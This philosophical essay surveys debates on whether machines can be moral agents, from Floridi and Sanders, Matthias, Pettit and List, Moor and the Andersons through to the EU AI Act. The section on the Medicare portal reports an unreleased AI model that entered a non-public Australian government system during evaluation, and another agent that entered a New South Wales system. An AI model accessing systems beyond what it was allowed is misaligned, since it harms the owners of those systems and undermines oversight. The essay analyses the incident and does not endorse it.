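Floridi and Sanders also needed a way to say that an agent is good or evil without referring to its motives. They use a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a given level and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a tolerance, which is the highest value they will accept. If *x*(*t*) stands for the values of the observables at time *t*, *f* for the threshold function and *τ* for the tolerance, the agent is morally good if

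*f*(*x*(*t*)) ≤ *τ* at every time *t*,

and morally evil if some action takes it over the limit.

One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is a future hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature. Here *f* is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, and the thermostat is good as long as it keeps that distance within the tolerance. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. Floridi and Sanders accept that nobody may be able to write down such a function for human beings, and that communities usually set these limits by some form of consensus.

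Calling an agent evil because it went outside its limits once would be very harsh as a judgment of character. A thermostat that kept a ward comfortable for ten years would count as evil after a single power cut. The rule makes more sense as a standard for equipment, since engineers routinely reject a component that goes outside its limits once, whatever the reason. "Good" and "evil" then mean "acceptable" and "unacceptable". People decide what is acceptable when they choose the agent's function and set the tolerance, and the agent need not have any view about it.

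Floridi and Sanders modelled their treatment of evil machines on the ways people censure one another. Engineers would monitor and modify a machine in cases where a community would express mild disapproval of a person, and would move it to a disconnected part of the network where the community would isolate the person. The equivalent of capital punishment is deletion without a backup. Antivirus programs already offered a similar choice between repairing, quarantining and deleting an infected file. Floridi and Sanders also thought that most of the rules for engineers in the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics could apply to artificial agents, although they were unsure how a program might improve public understanding of computing. A review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly describes a later statement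 by Floridi as a move from punishment and reward to "accountability and censure".

None of this is punishment in the sense that troubled Strawson's pessimists. Floridi and Sanders say that re-engineering a harmful program no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river that floods. The comparison is convincing, but people build banks without first deciding that the river is a moral agent, so it is unclear why Floridi and Sanders need to call the program one before repairing it. The best answer is probably that adaptability makes a practical difference. A program that learns may find another way to cause the same harm after engineers correct it, so they have to keep watching it and may need to retrain it or take it out of use. This is a good reason to distinguish adaptive machines from rivers and toasters, but a weaker reason to use the word "moral".

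### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, also from 2004, considers the same kind of machine but reaches a different conclusion. It takes its conditions for responsibility from the literature on humans, citing Strawson as well as Fischer and Ravizza. To be responsible for something, a person must have suitable control over it. She must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have alternatives to choose from.

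Matthias thought that assigning responsibility works well with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave in normal use, and someone who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. Even a candle has an unwritten operating manual. If I burn my house down with a candle that works properly, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Some of these machines learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work and not a sign that someone built them badly. In the neural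 networks that Matthias describes, the learned information is spread across the strengths of many connections, and an engineer cannot read it as she could read a list of rules. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he called these cases the responsibility gap.

Some of Matthias's cases are more convincing than others. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant that it would tell more healthy people they have one. Matthias says that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for these false alarms if everyone knows the program's limits. But the designers chose to have more false alarms for a good reason and could explain that choice to a patient, so they are answerable for it even though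 they may not be to blame. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer who failed to warn buyers about the lift might be responsible for selling it, though not for the particular delay. Much of the apparent gap may close once we ask about the decision to build, sell or use a machine instead of about its last movement.

Even if the responsibility gap is real, it does not show that the machine is a moral agent. Inferring that the machine is responsible because no human is assumes that someone must be, and Matthias gives a reason to reject that assumption. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anybody else is responsible, so society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance after other accidents. Nobody would conclude that the vehicle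 was to blame. Matthias also says in a note that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines, and he leaves open whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence.

People can also accept the responsibility gap and respond in other ways. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, it is wrong to use such weapons in war. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines altogether was unrealistic. Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. They hold that designers, owners, managers and users may all be responsible for the same harm, and that the difficulty is then how to divide the responsibility among them.

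Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split Matthias's problem into four. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Those involved may be unable to explain what they did through the machine, which is a gap in moral accountability. Officials may be unable to give the public such an explanation. Engineers may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. These problems need different remedies. Calling the machine a source of evil may help engineers find what needs fixing, but it doesn't explain the false diagnosis to the patient or make the next engineer more careful.

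### Companies as moral agents

Philosophers had already met a similar problem with companies. Floridi (2013) notes that the debate about whether legal persons can be moral agents goes back at least to the early 1980s, and that the spread of autonomous machines has revived it. The best-known recent defences of corporate moral agency are Philip Pettit's article *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) and his book with Christian List, *Group Agency* (2011).

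Pettit discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Nearly 200 people died. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts convicted no individual of a crime that seemed to match the disaster. Pettit thought that in such cases the individual shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. If we can hold only individuals responsible, people who want to escape blame will also have a reason to organise so that no one person does anything very bad.

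Floridi and Sanders had a similar worry, but Pettit and List do not respond to it by requiring less of an agent. In their account, a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a choice between options that differ in moral value, can understand the options and judge their value, and has the control needed to act on that judgement. These conditions are about as demanding as Fischer's for human beings, except that Pettit and List do not require consciousness.

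They also have to show that these judgements belong to the group, not just to its members. Suppose that a hospital committee of three has to decide whether to approve a delivery cart. Its members agree that the cart is safe only if its brakes are reliable, the corridors are wide enough and the staff are properly trained. Each member doubts a different one of these conditions, so each privately thinks the cart is unsafe. If the committee votes on each condition separately, each will pass by two to one, and the committee will approve the cart. If it votes on the cart as a whole instead, it will reject it unanimously, even though a majority accepts each condition for approving it. A group that wants to be consistent over time may therefore have to hold views that its members do not hold.

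When the cart then knocks someone over, each member can say that she thought it was unsafe, but this is a poor excuse because any of them could have spoken up before the cart went into service. The example is better evidence that the committee can have its own judgement than that its members are innocent. Pettit and List do not need the members to be innocent, because they think individuals remain responsible for their parts in a decision even when the group is held responsible for it.

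Floridi and Sanders also count companies as agents, but only because a company can be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Both they and Pettit and List start from harm too large to be explained by any individual's faults. They set different conditions for agency because they want to respond to the agent in different ways. Pettit and List want to be able to blame a company, expect it to see why, and have it reform itself, so the company must be able to understand criticism. Floridi and Sanders want to monitor, repair or delete a machine, which does not require the machine to understand anything.

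### Moral factors and escaping designers

Philip Brey thinks we can recognise the moral importance of machines without calling them agents. His "structural ethics" (Brey 2014) studies networks of people and things. He calls any component with moral implications a moral factor, and he offers this as an alternative to theories that attribute moral agency to artifacts. A speed bump outside a school is morally important because it makes drivers less likely to kill children, although we would not say it acts. The cart's route-planning software would also be a moral factor, as would the width of the corridor and the hospital's staffing policy. Brey allows that future robots may be able to deliberate about moral matters somewhat as people do, but he expects them to lack other features that full agents need.

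Brey's proposal has an advantage over Floridi and Sanders's for preventing harm, because it directs attention to everything that produced an accident, including parts that do not learn or move. The old man in the corridor may have fallen because the cart misclassified him, the lighting was bad and there was no handrail, and an investigator looking for an agent may stop at the cart. Floridi and Sanders can reply that an adaptive cart might change its behaviour next week and a handrail will not, so it is useful to have a separate word for things that can. Brey could accept a term such as "adaptive moral factor", which would mark the distinction without implying, as he objects to doing, that the cart has joined the moral community.

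A more common worry is that designers will use the machine as a scapegoat. Stahl (2004) was concerned that giving computers moral status could give people an excuse to evade their own responsibility. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller took up the point in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, arguing that some levels of abstraction are dangerous because they hide the people who make and use a computer system. They wanted descriptions of such systems to keep them tied to those people. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also attacks the foundations of Floridi and Sanders's theory, including its use of the three conditions and the idea that viewing something as a system at a certain level could be enough to make it a moral agent.

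Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf made the worry more precise in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's, and imagine a program controlled by a table of rules. If the program cannot change its table, the designer can see that it is only doing what she set it to do. They conclude that it is not a moral agent and that she is fully responsible for its behaviour. They then suppose that a program can rewrite its whole table, learn, and satisfy every condition that Floridi and Sanders set. Even then, they argue, the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility, because she decided to release something that could change in ways she could not predict.

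Floridi and Sanders reply to all of these critics that accountability in their sense does not compete with responsibility. If the cart is the source of the harm, the hospital may still be responsible for having bought it and the manufacturer for having tested it badly. They also write that the creators of artificial agents have a special responsibility for them. Logically, then, their theory excuses nobody. But they also present it as a way to stop the search for a responsible individual, and a manufacturer's lawyer would find that very useful. "Accountable" is also an unfortunate word, because people could easily hear "the machine is accountable" as meaning that nobody else has to answer for the harm.

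Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of entity, so we don't need to invent a new concept of agency or ban the machines. In a companion article, *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, he draws on recent accounts of human responsibility that distinguish attributability, accountability and the ability to give reasons for what one did. People often meet the requirements for one without the others, and we adjust our responses accordingly. Tigard suggests we could do the same with machines.

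Tigard is right that ordinary practice is flexible. We correct children, make allowances for the confused and expect more from a surgeon than from a trainee. But we usually have some reason to think that these people can understand part of what we say. Responding to a machine as though it were accountable might still improve its behaviour, if it learns from correction, and might help people express what they expect of it. Those benefits are less help in deciding whether the machine could also owe anyone an apology, because the accounts Tigard borrows from were meant for beings who can care, or fail to care, about other people. His proposal is strongest where the aim is to improve future behaviour, but the responsibility gap matters least in those cases.

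### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how people respond when a machine is the most obvious source of a wrong. On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learnt of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The company said the model had been searching for answers and had not reached any personal health records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

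On 6 October, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about the incident in Sydney. The company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the access if the company had not sent its email. When members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said that people there had seen the matter as technical and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as accepting that this was a mistake.

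The government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, and it also began a review of its own computer systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) then reported on emails and text messages that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

Floridi and Sanders's theory fits part of this well. The agent interacted with its surroundings and chose its own steps, and models in training change with experience, so it probably meets their three conditions. If the threshold is that an agent should never enter a system without permission, the agent crossed it. OpenAI's reported response also resembles the mildest form of censure on their list. The company says it added precautions to its training environments and now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if one misuses the internet. It is also checking its agents' earlier activity, as far back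 as November 2025, for other breaches. Engineers had to identify the agent as the source to do any of this, but they did not have to decide whether it deserved blame.

But the committee wanted explanations and an apology from people. Much of its criticism was about the weeks between August and 10 September, when OpenAI knew about the access and Australia did not. There is no responsibility gap there, since people decided whom to tell and when. The access itself is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Kwon described it as accidental, and nobody seems to have told the model to enter the portal. Still, OpenAI chose to run the evaluation and decided how closely to watch it. Its ability to add an alarm afterwards suggests that it could have had more control in June, though this is not enough to show negligence.

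Kwon did not say which individuals had decided to wait. He apologised for the company, and the committee treated the company as able to see why its conduct was wrong and change it. Pettit and List require this ability of a corporate agent, and there is some evidence that OpenAI has it. Shortly before the hearing, the company found that one of its agents had also got into a New South Wales government system, and Kwon said the company alerted the state within 48 hours.

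## Designing machines that act correctly

Floridi and Sanders wrote for people who want to find the source of a harm that has already happened. Before a machine hurts anyone, its builders have to decide how it should behave, so they look for conditions they can write into a specification and test. Before a delivery cart leaves the factory, an inspector can test whether it gives way to stretchers, even in a corridor it has never travelled along, but she can't test whether it has free will.

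The specification is still hard to write. Allen and colleagues note that people judge a chess computer by whether it wins and a robotic vacuum cleaner by whether the floor is clean, but have no such measure for a robot with many uses. It is unclear whether such a robot should hurry to help a stranger if that makes it late with its owner's errands, or whether it should hand over to a human whenever all its options might hurt someone. Designers also cannot settle every case in advance, because a machine with many makers may behave in ways that none of them foresaw. Allen and colleagues therefore wanted machines that could assess for themselves whether an option was ethically acceptable.

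### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, tried to say what designers should aim for. He divided ethical agents into four kinds in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and later described them with everyday examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner keep appointments. Moor also imagines a program that stores only the last two digits of each year. It compares dates correctly until 2000 and incorrectly afterwards, so it turns from an ethical impact agent into an unethical one although nobody has altered it.

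Designers make an implicit ethical agent by building ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into how it works. A cash machine checks that the customer has enough money, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. It has no notion of honesty, but its designers made sure it would not cheat anyone. Moor's example of the opposite is a computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

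An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in various situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In 2009 Moor had to take his main example from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He hoped for a real agent that could decide whom to help first and distribute aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, when the human relief effort went badly.

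A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements, and it has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

Moor advised designers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought implicit agents were too modest a goal, because increasingly independent machines would meet conflicts that a fixed safety feature could not resolve. He considered full agents too ambitious, since nobody knows whether a machine could ever be one. Engineers could make progress on explicit agents without waiting for philosophers to agree about consciousness.

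Moor argued that a machine could do ethics without being aware of what it is doing, just as a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it properly. He also argued that people think free will matters because humans have to resist temptation, but a designer could leave temptation out of a robot and make it more like an angel than we are. Such a robot would not satisfy the Kantians whom Haksar describes, because they admire moral effort and it makes none. But someone stranded on a roof by a flood has little reason to care whether the robot that sends the boat had to resist temptation.

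Moor also proposed a way to test whether a robot meets his target. Because people often disagree about ethics, he preferred asking the robot to justify its decisions to comparing them with those of good human decision-makers. If its justifications were as persuasive as a good human's, they would be evidence of its competence in that area, though perhaps not in any other. Competence does not settle whether people should let the robot decide. Even if it were competent to choose my dinner, I could reasonably want to choose it myself.

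### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen replaced Moor's four kinds with two scales. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), one scale measures how autonomous a machine is and the other how sensitive it is to moral considerations. Autonomy here mainly means how far the machine can work without human direction.

A hammer is low on both scales and an ordinary adult is high on both, but a machine can be high on one and low on the other. An autopilot flies for hours without help, but it holds its course the same way whether the aircraft carries passengers or bombs. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may take account of many moral considerations but have no power to act on them.

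Machines with much autonomy and little sensitivity cause the most concern. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, who wrote that "the greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards". Allen encountered a mild case when he drove from Texas to California and tried to buy petrol with a card he had not used on the way. The card company's computer flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious and blocked his account. The computer could leave a customer without fuel, but presumably had no way to consider what that would mean for him. Allen telephoned the company, and a person listened to his story and removed the block.

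The scales suggest that engineers can address such cases by making the machine more sensitive or giving it less autonomy. Allen and colleagues accepted that if building artificial moral agents turned out to have clear limits, people would have to intervene more in machines' decisions. Either remedy might satisfy a designer, who wants to know how much sensitivity a particular job needs. The scales are less useful to someone who wants to blame the machine, because they do not show how much sensitivity or autonomy would make blame fair.

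### A correct action and a principle

In 2007 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued for conditions that a machine could meet without having a mind like ours. They thought the standard view confused doing what is morally correct with being morally responsible for it. Responsibility requires intentionality and some kind of free will. They held that to act correctly, a machine need only do what the situation morally requires and be able to justify its action by citing an acceptable ethical principle it is following.

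The Andersons found emotion a harder case. A person who acts well has to be sensitive to other people's suffering, and usually gets this sensitivity from having suffered herself. They thought a machine might learn to take suffering into account without feeling anything. They added that emotions often stop people from doing what they know is right.

They insisted on a principle so that people could check the machine's reasons. Unlike a list of correct responses, a principle can also guide a machine in situations its programmers did not foresee.

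The Andersons then built a small example. A nurse recommends a treatment, a competent adult patient refuses it, and she has to decide whether to accept his refusal or try again to change his mind. She has duties to respect his autonomy, avoid harming him and promote his welfare. For each duty, the program scores both actions from −2, for a serious violation, to +2, for full satisfaction, then subtracts one score from the other. For example, if accepting the refusal scores −1 for avoiding harm and trying again scores +1, trying again is ahead by 2 on that duty. The program has to learn how large a lead, on which duties, makes one action better than the other.

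There were 18 possible cases of this kind. The Andersons gave the program four of them with the correct answers, and the same four in reverse as examples of wrong answers. The program used these to derive a principle that also gave the correct answer in the other 14. The principle is that the nurse should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm him at all or seriously damage his welfare. According to the Andersons, nobody had stated this principle explicitly before.

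They used the principle in an advice program, MedEthEx, and in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor tells EthEl how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine could do, and how quickly the harm would occur or the benefit disappear. EthEl reminds the patient when the principle favours a reminder. If he keeps refusing, EthEl leaves him alone until the likely harm or loss is serious enough to justify telling the doctor.

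This is evidence that a program can extend agreed judgements to new cases, but the cases all involved the same kind of dilemma, with three duties and two possible actions. The Andersons took the correct answers from a book on medical decision-making and assumed that experts in the field would agree with those answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a machine should do when experts disagree. The Andersons later accepted this limit in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where they recommended keeping a human involved in some cases, such as when people disagree about the ethics.

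### A triage program that is always right

Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients should see a doctor first after a bus crash. The program always makes the right choice, and each time it displays a rule for that choice, such as "Doctors should start with the patient who will die soonest without treatment and can survive with it."

The program could work in two ways. It could apply the rule to each patient, so that changing the rule would change the order of treatment. Or it could choose by matching patients to patterns in old hospital records, while a separate component looks for a rule that fits the choice. The families in the waiting room would see the same thing on the screen either way. Both versions might pass Moor's test, which relies on persuasive justifications, but only the first meets the Andersons' condition that the machine be following the principle it cites.

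If the program were always right, patients would have no reason to prefer either version, but no hospital could know that in advance. If the rule determines the program's choices, staff can examine it to predict how the program will handle an unusual patient. Otherwise, the rule on the screen may reassure them without helping them predict the next case. So the Andersons' extra condition is worth having, and an engineer can test for it by altering the rule.

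Unlike the triage program, Huckleberry Finn has no principle to cite for his action when he helps Jim. He therefore fails the Andersons' condition, yet Arpaly thinks he deserves praise. The program meets the condition, but praising it would be pointless except as a compliment to its designers. The Andersons could accept both verdicts, because they wanted to know what makes a machine fit to act, while Arpaly was asking when a person is praiseworthy.

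If a nurse enters the wrong blood pressure and someone dies, the hospital's program can display the rule it applied, but it cannot feel remorse or be held responsible for the death. The Andersons regard a machine's lack of responsibility as an advantage. In *Responses to a Critique*, they write that they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it. A hospital could therefore accept their whole account and still need to decide, before the next emergency, which people will answer for the program's mistakes.

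### Safe machines or moral machines

By stipulating that the program is always right, I have also avoided asking whether anyone needs such a machine. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) argues that nobody has given a good reason to build one.

One common reason given for designing machines that act correctly is that robots will inevitably enter hospitals, homes and war zones, where moral problems arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that something can be in such a place without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with matters of life and death but leaves the decision to the operator.

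Another reason given for building morality into robots is that they might hurt people. Lawnmowers might too, but manufacturers reduce that danger by putting a guard over the blades, which doesn't require the machine to be moral. If a machine is too complex for anyone to predict, people can restrict where they use it. AlphaGo may surprise its designers, for example, but it does no harm by making an unexpected move in a board game.

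Some machine ethicists hope that a moral robot would refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such a refusal could put someone in danger, as when a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner but her car detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. They also doubt that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, since we would need to know the moral truth to judge whether they were. Even if we knew it, people who handed over their decisions to machines might lose moral skills that they need for a good life. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not think that programming an ethical theory would teach us much about human morality either, because emotion and circumstance influence people's judgements more than theories do. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

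Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three situations in which safety is not enough. A robot can be safe, in that it will not push you into a river, and still not pull you out if you fall in. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. And a robot designed only for safety might press medicine on a patient who has a right to refuse it. They argue that in such situations the machine needs to make a moral judgement if a human cannot make it in time or has another good reason to leave it to the machine.

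Formosa and Ryan are right that "make it safe" doesn't tell a machine what to do when it can save only one of two people. But that doesn't show that the machine needs to do any moral reasoning. A hospital committee could do the reasoning in advance and give the triage program a fixed procedure for ordering treatment. Formosa and Ryan's example of a simple explicit agent is a car that steers towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because this will maximise happiness. A programmer could produce the same movement by writing "steer towards the lane with fewer people", without mentioning happiness. They admit that the line between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes unclear. The case for explicit agents is stronger when the committee cannot foresee the conflict, but that is also when it is hardest to know whether the machine will get it right.

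Machine ethicists want different things from these machines. Adam Poulsen, who wrote *Responses to a Critique* with seven others, wants care robots that can adapt to each patient's values, because there are too few human carers. He would not let a surgical robot adapt in this way, since an ethical adjustment during an operation might injure the patient. Alan Winfield, one of his co-authors, doubts that anyone should use artificial moral agents in the real world. He wants to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and he thinks this requires an agent that can represent itself and others and predict the consequences of their actions. Winfield sets this condition on the machine's inner workings because he wants to explain moral behaviour, and a hospital that only wanted the right patient treated first would not need it.

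### What the word "moral" adds

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, think that both sides of this dispute have neglected the main question. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot capable of autonomous moral reasoning, and Formosa and Ryan define it as one that makes ethical judgements and acts on them. Neither definition explains what makes reasoning moral or what a moral agent is. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly complain that Moor lists four kinds of moral agent without saying what a moral agent is.

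Sison and Redín also accuse this literature of equivocation, because it uses "ethical" in different senses as though the word had only one. When Formosa and Ryan follow Moor and call a kettle an ethical impact agent, "ethical" means only that it can help or hurt people. For a cash machine, it means safe and reliable. An explicit agent is "ethical" because its algorithm contains ethical rules, but Sison and Redín think this makes no more difference than if the rules were mechanical. Only a full agent would be ethical in the ordinary sense, and no machine is one. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all.

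Sison and Redín base their own account on Aristotle's distinction between production and action. A carpenter can make a good table without being a good man, because the value of his work lies in the table. When someone tells the truth to her own disadvantage, part of the goodness of the act lies in her. They hold that machines only produce, because a machine works towards goals that others have set and cannot depart from its algorithm. A moral agent acts voluntarily, chooses her ends as well as her means, and has to judge well in every part of life, not just in one domain.

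This explains more about human virtue than Moor's typology does, but it may not trouble an engineer. The Andersons had already considered the view that ethics is about what sort of person to be, but set it aside because they were concerned only with what machines do. The point about algorithms also needs more support. If determinism is true, no human can depart from the laws of nature, yet Fischer thinks people could still be responsible.

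The charge of equivocation is harder to dismiss. Engineers may define their terms as they like, and nobody thinks a computer's "memory" involves feelings about the past. One way to test whether "moral agent" is equally harmless is to replace it with a plainer phrase, such as "machine that follows ethical rules", and see which arguments still work. The argument that a medicine reminder should weigh harm against a patient's wishes works just as well with the plainer phrase.

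The argument that people would trust artificial moral agents is harder to defend. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins draw on a distinction between trusting and relying. If a lift breaks down, I am disappointed, but if a friend lets me down, I may feel betrayed. Calling a robot "moral" encourages its users to think that it cares about them, as a friend might. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom they quote, calls the word a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in human concepts that have no part in how the machine operates. A patient told that EthEl is a moral agent may expect loyalty, but she can rely only on a principle learned from four examples.

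The Andersons sometimes borrow in this way themselves. They defend their demand for principles by comparing it to Kant's view that people deserve praise only when they act from duty, not when they merely do what duty requires. Moor likewise writes that explicit agents act "from" ethics. But Kant admired people who did their duty when they might have acted from some other motive, and EthEl has no other motive to overcome. The Andersons have good practical reasons for wanting a principle, but the comparison with Kant only makes the machine sound more admirable.

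The introduction to Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* similarly describes machines that can function "in an ethically responsible manner". The Andersons mean that the machine acts responsibly, not that anyone could hold it responsible for its actions, a distinction Susan Anderson had drawn as early as 1995. Readers who don't know her work could easily miss it. Tolmeijer and colleagues write about "ethical machines" and avoid the word "agent", though readers could still misunderstand "ethical". Engineers can therefore legitimately use "moral agent" as a technical term for how a machine behaves, but this use doesn't justify telling people how to feel about the machine.

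### Generative systems and the AI Act

Moor had in mind machines that either contained ethical rules or did not, and language models are harder to classify. A model resembles an explicit agent in that it can state Kant's principles and apply them to a new dilemma. But it may produce its justification in the same way as the rest of its text, and the justification may not be what led it to its answer. An engineer could alter the triage program's rule to see what changed, but may find no single rule to alter in a language model.

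Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses Moor's typology in light of such systems and the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's risk. Czyszczoń finds that the typology still works well for older programs that follow fixed rules, but less well for generative systems, whose output is partly probabilistic and may go beyond the limits their designers had in mind. Most current applications, including self-driving cars and content filters, would count as implicit agents because their good behaviour comes from built-in safety constraints. This puts self-driving cars in the same class as cash machines, so the classification is of little help to regulators.

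Czyszczoń proposes adding three factors to the typology and connecting each with duties under the Act: a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability. Complex systems need risk management, autonomous ones need meaningful human oversight, and unpredictable ones need records and explanations that let people trace what happened. A system's risk level may also change as its makers modify it, so a judgement about its status on the day of sale may soon be out of date.

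The duties will take effect later than Czyszczoń expected. The Act was to become fully applicable in 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's revised rules on product liability, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, make it easier for injured people to claim compensation for defective software. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault or that the software was a moral agent.

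Czyszczoń's three factors include autonomy, which is also one of Wallach and Allen's scales, but not sensitivity to moral considerations. This omission makes sense for a regulator. A medical language model might discuss a patient's right to refuse treatment sensitively and still invent a drug interaction, which doctors might believe because the model writes fluently. A regulator using the three factors would focus on the invented interaction and give the model no credit for its sensitivity. Czyszczoń accepts, however, that researchers still have to work out how much unpredictability or autonomy should trigger a duty.

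## Judging moral agency from behaviour

Engineers and regulators look at what a machine does because they want it to do the right thing. Some philosophers look at behaviour because they want to know whether a machine is a moral agent, and they think behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of moral agency, in machines or in other people.

Suppose a home help forgets to collect an elderly woman's heart tablets. The helper apologises, explains that she misread the date, and brings the next month's tablets a day early. The woman concludes that the helper understood she had let her down. She has seen only what the helper said and did, not any understanding or regret. If a household robot forgot the tablets, gave the same apology and brought the next month's tablets early, it is not obvious why she should conclude anything different.

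Behdadi and Munthe call this line of thought the epistemic argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Nobody can observe another person's mind directly.
2. We still have good enough reason to regard other adults as moral agents, and that reason is how they behave, including how they explain themselves.
3. If behaviour is a good enough reason in one case, the same behaviour is a good enough reason in another, unless the cases differ in some relevant way.
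4. A machine could behave as other adults do without differing from them in any relevant way.

It follows that we would have good enough reason to regard such a machine as a moral agent. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second may leave out part of our reason for trusting other people's words, and if it does, the fourth is doubtful too. But even philosophers who accept all four premises disagree about what the argument shows.

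### Two conclusions from one argument

Floridi and Sanders objected that requiring a moral agent to have intentional states assumes "some sort of privileged access" to those states, which nobody can guarantee in practice. From this, functionalists infer that moral agency consists only in the observable features we actually use to pick out moral agents. *Do others mind?*, an article about moral agents without mental states, likewise argues that requiring internal states is philosophically unsound because of the problem of other minds, and offers a functionalist account instead.

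This argument infers too quickly what something is from how we detect it. Doctors once diagnosed diabetes by tasting a patient's urine for sugar. They had no better test, but sweet urine was only a sign of the disease, and a doctor could taste sugar and be wrong about the patient. Similarly, the woman may have only her helper's behaviour to go on and still be judging something other than that behaviour.

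In *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010), Linda Johansson proposes that we use the same criteria for robots as for humans when we ascribe moral responsibility. We judge whether humans understood a situation from their behaviour and the reasons they give, and she thinks we should do the same with robots. According to Behdadi and Munthe, she accepts that a moral agent needs desires and beliefs, and perhaps consciousness. But she argues that if something shows the usual signs of these states, we should treat it as if it had them.

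Behdadi and Munthe see three ways of understanding this "as if". Johansson might think that consciousness is distinct from its outward signs, but that only the signs matter in practice. She might think that consciousness simply is the signs. Or she might have no settled view about what consciousness is and be making only a practical recommendation. Behdadi and Munthe prefer the last reading because it commits her to the least.

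They also use Johansson's position against Floridi and Sanders, whom they read as arguing from economy that we should do without a concept of moral agency that requires consciousness if we can. Johansson shows that we can keep that concept and go on ascribing agency as before, so the difficulty of knowing other minds gives us no reason to change it. Floridi and Sanders's aim of finding and correcting the sources of harm may still be a reason to change the concept, but the epistemic argument adds little to it.

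New information affects the two conclusions differently. A technician might open the household robot and find that the apology is a recording that plays whenever the robot logs a task as late. On Johansson's view, as on the older view of diabetes, the woman had a reasonable belief and now has grounds to give it up. On Floridi and Sanders's view, nothing has changed at the level of abstraction at which she deals with the robot, so if it was an agent at that level before, it still is.

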